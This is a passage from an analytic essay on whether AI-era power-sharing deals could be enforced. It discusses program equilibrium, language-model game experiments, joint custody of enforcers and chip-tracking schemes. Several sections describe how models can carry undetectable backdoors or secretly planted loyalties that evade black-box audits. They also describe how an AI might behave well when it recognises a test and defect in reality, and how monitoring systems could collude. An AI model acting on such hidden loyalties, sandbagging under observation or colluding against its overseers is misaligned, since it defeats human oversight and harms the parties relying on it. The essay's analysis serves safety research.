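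*On owning galaxies* rejects the premise of the dispute. It argues that people who expect to exchange company shares for moons and galaxies lack imagination, because property rights may not survive the arrival of superintelligence. A commenter agreed that their survival isn't obvious but thought it was one possibility worth planning for. An AI that had humanity's interests at heart might redistribute everything, but companies are not trying to build one. They are more likely to build systems that follow a written specification, and such systems might leave existing claims in place. Enforced agreements make property rights more likely to survive, because property lasts as long as someone will defend it, and the enforcer's job is to defend it.

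Other readers worried more about dictators than about rich individuals. If the United States and China develop advanced AI together and divide space between them, perhaps in proportion to population, an autocrat could receive a guaranteed share and do as he liked with it. One reader estimated that as many as 10^52 future people might live under such a ruler. That figure depends on speculative assumptions about how densely people could settle the universe, but it would be bad enough if one person's ideology ruled even a single star system forever.

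Defenders of the scenario answer that its rules forbid slavery and torture, and could also give people a right to leave. They point out that Europeans once fought over religion, and that agreeing to tolerate each other worked better than trying to win. They also expect even dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years. This last argument is weak if believers can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful. Some would surely do so, and others might copy them to prove their devotion.

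The right to leave is probably the most important safeguard, and it would need an enforcer willing to act against a ruler inside his own territory. Forethought's nightwatchmen would prevent one settlement from attacking another, which would protect a dictator from outsiders trying to free his subjects as well as from conquerors. An enforcer that protected borders but not the right to leave would make a dictator's subjects worse off than they are on Earth, where tyrants face the threat of attack from their neighbours.

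### Whether an unequal peace is still worth having

An unequal division may still be far better than the alternatives. At 80/20 odds, B gets 2,150 units from the bargain, while racing is worth about 6. *Introducing Plan A* presents the AI 2040 scenario as a floor, a standard for judging other plans. The critic of the epilogue ranked its future among the best 5% of realistic outcomes, and objected only that this did not make a permanent underclass acceptable.

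B has good reason to sign something, because war or a lost race would be worse, but that does not justify these terms. Any share above 1,585 units would leave A better off than racing, so B could in principle get as many as 8,415. An equal split would still give A more than three times the value of its fallback. Peace therefore doesn't require the inequality, which comes from A's ability to hold out for longer. B may be wise to give way, given how much it would lose if the talks collapsed, but outsiders judging the terms can ask for better ones.

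Permanence does not necessarily harm the weaker signatory, B, because it also protects B against further decline. Moorhouse's argument against waiting applies here too, since a later bargain might bring B better or worse terms, and a cautious B would rather be certain of its 2,150 units.

Enforcement would protect nothing for people with no share, and it would take away the chance to bargain that a change in the balance of power might give them. They may still want the pact if the alternative is a war that would kill them. Suppose a citizen's life is worth 20 under the pact, 35 if the rivals stay at peace without one and have to compete for popular support, and nothing if they fight. The citizen should want the pact only if the chance of war without it is above 43%. The rulers would sign at a much lower risk of war, because the pact would also free them from competing for popular support.

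## Whether a program can prove how it will act

The settlements described so far depend on a machine that the parties can trust. A ruler can lie about his intentions, and his rivals cannot read his mind. A short computer program is easier to trust, because anyone who has its code can work out what it will do. If two principals let programs decide for them, and each can read the other's program before either acts, they can check each other's promises directly.

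Game theorists usually study this idea in the prisoner's dilemma, a simple commitment problem. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

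### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose the players submit programs instead of choosing directly, and each program receives the other's code as its input. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called a stable outcome of this kind of game a program equilibrium. In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, traces the idea back to about 1984.

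The agreement is self-enforcing, and the penalty comes at the same moment as the breach, so a party cannot cheat and then grow too strong to punish. This holds only if neither party can replace its program after the other has read it, and if the programs control the weapons or money in question.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls Tennenholtz's solution fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. One extra space makes two otherwise identical programs different, and so does an added comment, as Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Two governments could agree on an exact text in advance, but this is difficult if the programs do anything complicated or if engineers write them at different times.

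### Cooperating because of a proof

A more robust program would look at what its rival does and ignore how the code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

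It is harder to see why two such programs would cooperate. To predict its copy's action, the program has to predict its own, which depends on the copy's. A simpler program that ran its copy to get the answer would never finish, because the copy would run its own copy in turn.

Proofs can avoid the circle because of a result in logic, Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows how this applies to the two programs. The programs' code guarantees that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. This meets the theorem's condition, so the proof exists.

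To see why the theorem holds, let S be the sentence "If S is provable, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard way to build self-referring sentences like this.

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. If that proof exists, the programs find it and cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate.
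3. The conclusion of step 2 is S itself, so the first two steps are a proof of S.
4. S is therefore provable, and by step 2 both programs cooperate.

Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the outcome depends on which prediction the programs try to prove. A program could instead search for a proof that the other will defect, defect if it finds one, and otherwise cooperate. If both programs follow this rule, the same four steps prove that both defect, even though the rule sounds friendlier. Two governments that programmed their systems to cooperate unless they found proof of a coming betrayal could therefore cause the betrayal they feared.

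A real computer also has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length. Two such programs still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since translated this theory into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

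### Cooperating after a simulation

Oesterheld's own program doesn't use proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies of the program meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first in turn, and so on. But each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain by cooperating outright, and all the levels above then copy that choice. The chain ends after about 20 levels on average, and both programs cooperate.

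An opponent that always defects gets 5 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates outright, and 1 in the rest. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, while an opponent that always cooperates gets 3.

| Opponent | Opponent expects | Oesterheld's program expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Cooperates half the time | 2.34 | 2.21 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |

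Against a defector, the program scores only 0.05 less than it would by defecting itself. A smaller probability would reduce this loss but make the simulations longer. With these payoffs, the probability must also stay below one third, because above that an opponent would gain by defecting occasionally.

The parties would not have to choose the same method. Oesterheld argues that this program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) addresses the same question. But a simulation is informative only if the simulated program cannot tell that it is in one. In the theory, it cannot tell because it receives the same input as in the real game. An AI system that can recognise a test might cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality.

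### Why readable code does not make a deal fair

Programs that can read each other make many bargains stable, including very unequal ones. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves this for every two-player game with a finite number of choices. Each player uses a "commitment device", such as a program, a contract or an agent with fixed instructions, that responds to the other player's device. With a rich enough set of devices, any possible division can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against a hostile opponent.

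In one of their examples, two players can each fight or relinquish. Two rulers who want the same throne could be in this position. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both relinquish, they get nothing. Both will fight if they can't make commitments. If they can, they can agree to a fair lottery for the throne, and the lottery is worth 5 to each.

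Each ruler gives his device a description of the lottery he wants and a number between 0 and 1. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. In a fair lottery, A gets the throne if the result is below 0.5. Neither ruler can rig the draw, because the result is random if either number is picked at random. If the descriptions differ, both devices fight. The devices also carry out the result, which deals with Powell's objection that the loser of a draw can still fight.

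An 80–20 lottery is just as stable, and gives A 8 and B 2. B cannot do better by refusing, because fighting would also give B only 2. The prisoner's dilemma allows similar inequality. Suppose A's program cooperates 60% of the time and B's always cooperates, and each defects if the other departs from this arrangement. A then expects 3.8 and B expects 1.8, which is still better for B than mutual defection. This remains true for B as long as A cooperates more than one third of the time.

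Kalai and colleagues suggest that the parties could use a smaller set of devices that supports only efficient outcomes, or only "fair" ones. That would help, but someone would have to decide which devices to allow, and the stronger party would have the same advantage in that negotiation as in any other.

The theorem extends to larger groups, where each member's minimum falls to what that member could secure against all the others acting together. A great power with nuclear weapons might still secure quite a lot. One member of a five-man junta could secure almost nothing against the other four, so an agreement could give him nearly any share and still be stable.

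Programs may help with private information as well as commitment. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a device can reveal a party's secrets on condition that the other side's device does something in return. This could make it safer for a government to disclose how far its AI programme has advanced.

### Extortion and the race to commit first

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1950s that a player can often gain by committing before the game begins. In the earlier $100 example, fighting is worth $30 to each side. Suppose A publishes a program that it cannot change and that will fight unless A receives $69. B's best reply is to accept the remaining $31. If B made the same demand first, B would get the $69. If both make this demand at once, they fight and get $30 each.

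Being first is therefore worth $38 more than being second, so both sides have a reason to deploy such a program before testing it properly. A single ruler may be more dangerous here than a state with a legislature, because he can commit overnight without asking anyone. The same method works for extortion, since letting B read the program could make A's earlier threat to fire a costly weapon believable.

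B can defend itself by making extortion unprofitable. Oesterheld suggests that a program facing a lopsided offer could still partly cooperate but punish the other side enough to remove its gain. For example, B's program could accept the demand for $69 only 51% of the time and fight otherwise. A would then expect $49.89, slightly less than the $50 it could get by proposing an equal split. On average, B would get only about 50 cents less than if it always gave in.

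This defence works only if A reads B's program before fixing its own. It also depends on a shared idea of what is fair. If A sincerely thinks it deserves $55, a program that defends an equal split this way would have to fight about a fifth of the time over a $5 difference. The parties could add a clause that lets their programs renegotiate when their demands clash. This could save both from a ruinous war, but it would not guarantee either a fair share.

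### What happens when language models play

Early tournaments gave little reason to think that programs could understand each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their rivals' code and played randomly. Oesterheld recalls another early tournament in which many programs searched a rival's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

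Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative program names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

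Newer models would probably do better, but the question was also much easier than a treaty partner's. It covered only ten rounds against one simple opponent, whereas a treaty partner would want to know how a system behaves in every situation where it might have an incentive to cheat. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and allowed a third group to deceive. Over ten stages, the agents in each pair rewrote their programs after reading each other's previous code and seeing the results. The researchers repeated this ten times.

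The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do much better than them. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. In a simulation where more successful types became more common, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a harder game, where players collected coins on a grid, the purely self-interested agents took over.

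These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they may seem, because each match lasted ten rounds, and players in a repeated game can cooperate without reading each other's code, by rewarding and punishing earlier moves. The agents' programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple strategies that responded to the other side's past moves. Rivals in the position of Fearon's gunslingers would not be able to cooperate this way.

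Glass's experiment removed repetition and replaced code with plain English. Each of nine short documents described when its player would share a sum of money with another player and when it would keep everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents in each pairing and decided what the first player would do. The highest score, 59.1 points, went to a strategy that shared only with players that would share with it. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

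When two players will each share only if the other does, their rules allow both to share or both to take. The programs of Barasz and colleagues reach cooperation by proof. Glass acknowledges that the language model in Glass's experiment simply chose the cooperative answer. Rivals who relied on such a model as a judge would be trusting its tendency to choose cooperation as well as each other's documents.

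The second-best strategy took from players that shared with everyone, because they rewarded selfishness. Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. The unconditional sharers died out in about 80% of them. In the rest, they survived because another strategy punished anyone who exploited them. Conditional cooperation can therefore work well for players who can retaliate while leaving those who cannot dependent on others' protection.

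Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs know only part of each other's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation to be stable, and more cooperation emerged as successful programs spread. They regard this as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could use the same transparency to collude. If each side's monitoring system in a treaty could read the other's code, the two systems might cooperate against both sides.

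### Why neural networks are harder to read

The proofs above concern programs short enough to reason about. An AI system able to run an army would probably be a neural network, whose weights do not by themselves show how it will act. Proving things about the output of a large network may be impossible in practice.

The principals could instead use a neural network to write a short program and bind themselves to that. This might be enough for a simple promise, such as a payment on a fixed date. But a peace treaty requires judgements, such as whether a troop movement is an exercise or the start of an invasion. A short program would have to rely on a neural network for that judgement, so the principals still couldn't read the part of the system that determines when the readable rule applies.

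One side might also tamper with the network. A backdoor is a hidden feature that changes a model's behaviour when its input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that inspectors cannot feasibly detect some backdoors. In their first method, the signal works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An inspector who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from a clean model.

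Their second method hides a backdoor from inspectors who can also see the weights, but they proved this only for certain simple kinds of network. A clean inspection therefore cannot by itself rule out a backdoor, even if some backdoors can be detected, so the parties would also need some control over how the model was made, perhaps by training it jointly.

### Hidden loyalties

An enforcer could be biased without depending on a single secret signal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a model as secretly loyal if someone deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Such a model might take one fixed action in response to one trigger or, in the broadest form of loyalty, judge for itself when and how to help. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) warns that an attacker could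 create such a loyalty by corrupting a model's training data and then use the model to seize power.

An enforcer secretly loyal to A could favour it without attacking B, by classifying A's violations as accidents or responding to them too late. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, gives the examples of a model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the actor it favours and one that refuses to carry out a strike. If the enforcer helped to train its replacement, it could pass the loyalty on. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes this possibility. A could then keep an advantage for generations under a treaty that looked equal.

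In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a loyalty of this kind. They trained three sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined towards such acts. The models did this in about 70% of suitable test conversations. They almost never did it for other politicians, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

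The auditors used five kinds of prepared prompts and collected 30 answers from each model with each kind. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what triggered it but not whom it served. Once they knew the politician's name, the most successful method exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers, and most methods exposed it in far fewer. An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models could not reliably tell them from untampered ones until it knew both the name and the trigger.

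The results are somewhat less discouraging for a treaty between two rivals, because each already knows to look for a loyalty to the other. A method that exposes a loyalty in one answer out of six will probably find it if the auditor keeps asking. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful training examples with a much larger amount of harmless data, no method exposed the loyalty in more than about 3% of answers, and most methods never exposed it. A more capable model might also hide a loyalty better than the fairly small models they tested.

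Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples of the data for signs of tampering. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples rated most suspicious were harmful. When the harmful share fell to about 3%, one in three of the most suspicious samples was harmful, which could still be enough to start an investigation. But a rival would have to open its training data for this method to be used, and a skilled attacker might disguise the harmful examples. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, which may be more effective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for comparing auditing methods. The models have hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that they do not admit to when asked.

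How good an audit has to be depends on what the parties could get by fighting. In the example of a rising A and a declining B, B can accept at most a 9% chance that a rigged enforcer will leave it with nothing. Suppose B initially puts that chance at 20%. If an audit that would catch a rigged enforcer half the time finds nothing, B's estimate falls only to about 11%, and B still prefers to fight. The audit would have to catch at least 60% of rigged enforcers for B to accept the deal. In the $100 example, where B can accept a 40% risk, B would sign without any audit.

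There is some evidence of AI bias towards a powerful person. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that one widely used model regularly looked up a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour was easy to observe, and it does not show that anyone planted a secret loyalty.

FAI points out that the US executive branch has good reason to check whether models favour their developer or a foreign power, but little reason to check whether they favour the executive itself. A treaty would partly solve this problem because each side would want to find any loyalty to the other, but neither would have a reason to report a loyalty to both. Two co-rulers could inspect their enforcer honestly and thoroughly, find that it favoured them equally over everyone else, and approve it.

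## Whether rivals can jointly control the machines that enforce a deal

If rivals cannot tell from an AI system's weights how it will act, they can still try to ensure that none of them controls it alone. Under joint custody, nobody can run or change a system without the consent of several parties, much as some bank vaults open only when two people turn their keys. Proposals for AI apply this idea to weapons, computer chips and AI systems, and some replace human consent with a rule that the machine applies automatically. In each case, it matters who holds the machinery, what triggers it and how one party could take control of it.

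### How many keys

Suppose three powers, A, B and C, agree to hold 30 units each out of a total of 90. Together they build a machine to enforce the deal, and each keeps a digital key to it.

If the enforcer acts only when all three parties turn their keys, any one of them can block it. This prevents misuse, but it also lets each party block its own punishment. When A seizes C's 30 units, B and C will turn their keys but A will refuse, so the enforcer cannot act against A.

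If any two of the three keys can control the enforcer, B and C can punish A. But A and B can also turn it on C, who has done nothing wrong, and take 45 units each. C could then offer B 50 and keep 40, and A could respond by offering C 45, so no division would be safe while all three had keys. The first pair to form would therefore have good reason to cancel the third key at once, which would make the theft permanent.

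| Keys needed | Who can block a punishment | Who can take over the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Any one party, including the culprit | Only all three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two parties | Any two parties |
| 1 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one party |
| 3 of 5 | Any three parties | Any three parties |

Adding two neutral keyholders would help somewhat. Suppose each party other than the culprit has an 80% chance of voting for a deserved punishment, because the culprit may bribe or frighten it. If punishment takes two keys out of three, both of the other parties must vote for it, which happens 64% of the time. If it takes three keys out of five, at least three of the other four must vote for it, which happens 82% of the time. But it may be hard to find two keyholders that a great power can neither bribe nor frighten.

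The parties could also require two keys to punish a breach and all three to change the shares or cancel a key. A and B could still falsely accuse C, but they would gain less if the penalty destroyed C's resources instead of giving them to A and B.

Most of these proposals involve only two rivals. If punishment requires both rivals' keys, the culprit can block it, and if it requires only one, either side can attack the other whenever it likes. To avoid both problems, they must either admit a third keyholder or write the rules in advance, let the machine apply them, and use their keys only to change the rules. Neyman's night watchman follows the second plan, since the powers could change its duties only by consensus.

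A key controls only the machine's instructions. Whoever owns the building can still cut the power or send in soldiers, and whoever copies an AI's weights no longer needs a key to run it. Engineers could slow copying by limiting the speed of the machine's connection. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, though a short description of a valuable algorithm could still leak in minutes.

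A state can keep control of its key after any official dies, but the security of a co-ruler's key depends on his personal safety. If the machines freeze when a key is missing, co-rulers who kill a colleague also lose the use of the machines, which gives each of them some protection. They could still imprison a colleague and force him to sign.

### Retaliation that nobody has to order

The simplest enforcement method Moorhouse considers in the Forethought paper needs no shared machine. Two powers agree to grow in proportion, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. This works if each can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The SALT and START nuclear arms treaties worked roughly this way, with satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed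 vulnerable to retaliation.

If cooperation is worth 10 a year to each side, and each side values every year at 90% of the one before, future cooperation is worth 90 today. A breach is then worthwhile only if it gains more than 90 or leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Small differences in growth also add up. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years.

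Moorhouse suggests that AI could make retaliation more certain. Each side would put weapons under the control of its own AI system, which would punish a breach by the other side even if its own leaders no longer wanted to retaliate. The precedent is Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. An AI version could impose a small penalty for a small breach. The arrangement could fail if the owner kept a secret override, which would make the threat a bluff, or if an outsider fooled the sensors.

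Co-rulers might find such a system attractive as protection against assassination. But a third person who wanted both of them dead could murder one and frame the other, whom the system would then kill.

Alternatively, each side could install a system that damages its own side if it cheats. The owner would have a strong reason to stop the system from detecting a breach, so the rival would have to inspect it closely. Moorhouse admits that this only moves the problem of observing a breach back one step. B would be safer relying on a retaliation system it had built than on a self-punishment system A had built.

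### A shared army and a shared AI

Moorhouse's most ambitious proposal is an impartial military that the United States and China would build together. AI systems bound to the terms of the deal would control it, and a breach by either power would trigger it. A world police force has never been feasible because capturing it would become "the highest-stakes game in town". Moorhouse thinks AI could reduce this danger, since the two sides would design the controlling systems jointly and could in principle make the systems' motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. Given the evidence on hidden loyalties, it seems premature to expect motives that are tamper-proof and easy to verify.

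The joint force could be weaker than either power and still give the victim of an attack the advantage. If A and B each have a military strength of 100, a joint force of 40 puts the victim ahead, 140 to 100. But if A captures the force, A gains the same advantage over B. A force of 250 could defeat both powers together, and capturing it would leave A with 350 against B's 100. The smaller force is therefore less dangerous if captured, but it needs to grow along with the powers. If A reaches 150 while B stays at 100, B and the joint force can no longer stop A.

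The two powers could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union gradually did with trade policy, competition rules and, for many of them, currency. Each side would then need things that only the shared body provided, and would lose them if it broke the deal. This would deter a breach without either side holding a weapon over the other, but only for as long as the lost functions took to rebuild. If AI cut that time from years to weeks, it would weaken this deterrent while increasing the gain from breaking free. One side could also capture the shared body by filling it with loyal staff or software.

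Moorhouse also mentions a 2025 proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. In the version most relevant to enforcement, the rivals would train a successor to their existing systems and hold its weights in joint custody. No event would trigger the successor, because it would replace the systems each side might have used against the other. Capture would most likely happen during training, when one side could plant a hidden loyalty. Either side might also steal a copy of the weights and retrain it in private.

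Moorhouse is unsure whether any of these methods would hold a great-power deal together, but is "more hopeful than not", partly because the parties could combine several. Leaders might still reject the most promising ones as too strange and untested.

### Deposits, shields and self-destruction

Patell and Guest consider three further mechanisms, which they call speculative and far outside current American policy. They designed these mechanisms for one dominant state that wants to reassure its rivals, but two rivals could each adopt them.

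The first is escrow, a deposit held by a third party. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for that date and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing something that the United States could keep using, such as a large number of AI chips in a country that it has little control over. Americans would run the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

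A deposit of chips could also grow with the economy. In the earlier example, a rising A could save 360 out of a later output of 1,000 by breaking its promise to a declining B, so a deposit worth 36% of that output would be just enough to deter A. A powerful aggressor might take the deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the victim and the host at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack.

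An active shield, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, is a weapon that its owner holds but can fire only in response to an enemy attack. Rivals would have to be confident that the shields could not fire first, that they made up most of the owner's arsenal, and that the owner was not secretly building ordinary weapons to replace them. They would also have to agree on what counts as an attack, and each side would have reason to propose a test that it privately knew how to fake.

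Simpler locks are easier to agree on. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, using a lock that only has to detect the missile's location. States already fit nuclear weapons with locks called permissive action links, but these prevent unauthorised people from firing the weapons and do not restrain the government that owns them. Geographical locks would be little use to co-rulers who live in the same capital.

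With automatic degradation, a system that detected evidence of a first strike by its owner would lock or destroy some of the owner's assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. This is a detailed version of Moorhouse's self-punishing system. To abuse it, a rival would have to fake an attack by the owner, whereas an attacker defeats a shield by hiding a real attack from it, perhaps by jamming its sensors. Either could be easier, depending on the sensors.

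False alarms are a serious problem for any permanent automatic penalty. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year has about a 40% chance of at least one in fifty years. Requiring human approval would reduce that risk, but the culprit could then intimidate the people whose approval is needed.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the penalty, which reversed the usual effect of a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, but people still had to enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

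### Chips that enforce rules

A penalty built into computer chips would depend less on people. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which introduces devices called FlexHEGs, describes two kinds of comprehensive agreement they could support. In a verification-based agreement, the hardware helps show other parties what the chips have been doing. In a ruleset-based agreement, it stops the chips from breaking the agreed rules. The parties could also impose penalties at their own discretion.

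The chips' owner would keep them and use them normally, and an attempt to run a forbidden computation would trigger the restriction. An owner might capture the system by opening the device or extracting its secret cryptographic key, or more subtly by controlling updates. The rules will need to change as AI changes, and anyone who can send the chips new rules alone controls every chip in the agreement. Updates therefore raise the three-key problem again. Requiring unanimous approval would leave old restrictions in place after they had stopped working, while under majority rule the majority could write new ones against the minority.

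Patell and Guest note that two of the main writers on FlexHEGs would use them to preserve a balance of power between states even if one would otherwise pull far ahead. This would address Powell's mechanism directly by preventing the shift in power instead of punishing its misuse. But the technology may take several years to develop, and the chips would preserve any unfairness in the balance that existed when the parties installed them.

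### Counting the world's chips

The most detailed scheme for mutual control is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Each of the two governments regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing, without a single world regulator.

In *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would start by controlling the supply of new chips. Only a few firms, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. They would then trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide because some use as much electricity as a power station produces. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could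 locate 98.5% of the chips.

Once located, the chips would go to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Monitoring equipment there would take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which includes a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimates the cost at a few billion dollars at first and then 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

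Kokotajlo would go further than inspections and have companies publish what happens in their research data centres in real time. Conversations with customers would stay private. If auditors came only once a month, a company could do forbidden work between visits, or disguise it as safety research and get it past a small team of officials. Publication would let competitors and foreign governments look for violations too, and they would have a strong motive to find them.

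This openness is harder for co-rulers to accept than for states. A ruler who publishes the details of his AI programme reveals them to his subjects and foreign enemies as well as his partner. Co-rulers would probably prefer private inspections, which would not help anyone outside the agreement.

### What a hidden remainder could do

The scheme assumes that each government will cheat as much as it can. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses how much AI computing power China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began a year before the deal and the United States enforced the rules competently. The AI Futures Project's 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project.

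*Introducing Plan A* reports that a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate depends on how the speed of progress scales with computing power. If speed is proportional to computing power, the hidden project takes about 66 times as long as one with the other 98.5% of the chips. Work that would take the open projects two months would take the hidden one eleven years. If speed rises only with the square root of computing power, the hidden project takes about eight times as long, or sixteen months for the same work.

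Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should worry even more about the present, because the large projects that now operate freely could do it in much less time. This is a good argument for having some agreement, but a weaker one for a state deciding whether to rely on this agreement, since the open projects would hold back under it while a hidden one would not.

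The published research might also help the hidden project. Plan A allows the number of chips to grow quickly but tightly limits new algorithms, because algorithms can spread to a secret laboratory and chips cannot. A reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked what would happen if a hidden project invented a radically more efficient, brain-like design. The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading systems use seem to have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about past research, but much weaker evidence about research by AI systems.

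### Whether anyone would act on the evidence

Allowing so many new chips creates a danger if the deal collapses. In Kokotajlo's example, a country agrees to stop in 2029, when it is a year away from superintelligence. By 2033 it might have enough extra computing power to get there in a month. Plan A therefore requires each side to be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began.

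One method of joint control is a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving a code from the rival country. A government worried about hacking could add a cruder method, in which the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each power could send troops to seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before the troops arrived. Kokotajlo hopes that seizing the sites would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on Northern Virginia.

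The host countries would gain real power, because they too could destroy the machines on their soil. Kokotajlo thinks some countries would welcome this, and he would choose others if Canada or Mongolia refused. Friedman objects that the plan treats host countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests.

Friedman also doubts that vulnerability would keep the peace. Nuclear submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate, but an exposed data centre may tempt its owner to use it before losing it, or a rival to seize it during a false alarm. This objection is stronger against the foreign sites than against the codes, because a country that loses its own chips can still stop sending codes for the other side's chips, so neither gains much by acting first.

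A more basic problem is that the victim of a proven breach could decide that punishing it would do it too much harm. If the United States destroyed China's chips, it would expect to lose its own, along with whatever part of its economy depended on them. Tom Davidson therefore considers the threat of destroying chips weaker than nuclear deterrence, an objection the interviewer put to Kokotajlo.

Suppose the harm to the United States would be 30 from losing its new chips and 100 from Chinese domination. It should destroy the chips only if it thinks a Chinese breach has more than a 30% chance of leading to domination. As AI takes over more of the economy, the harm from losing the chips might rise to 60, which would raise the threshold to 60%. China could then run a project with a 50% chance of leading to domination, even while American inspectors watched, and expect no response harsher than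 tariffs.

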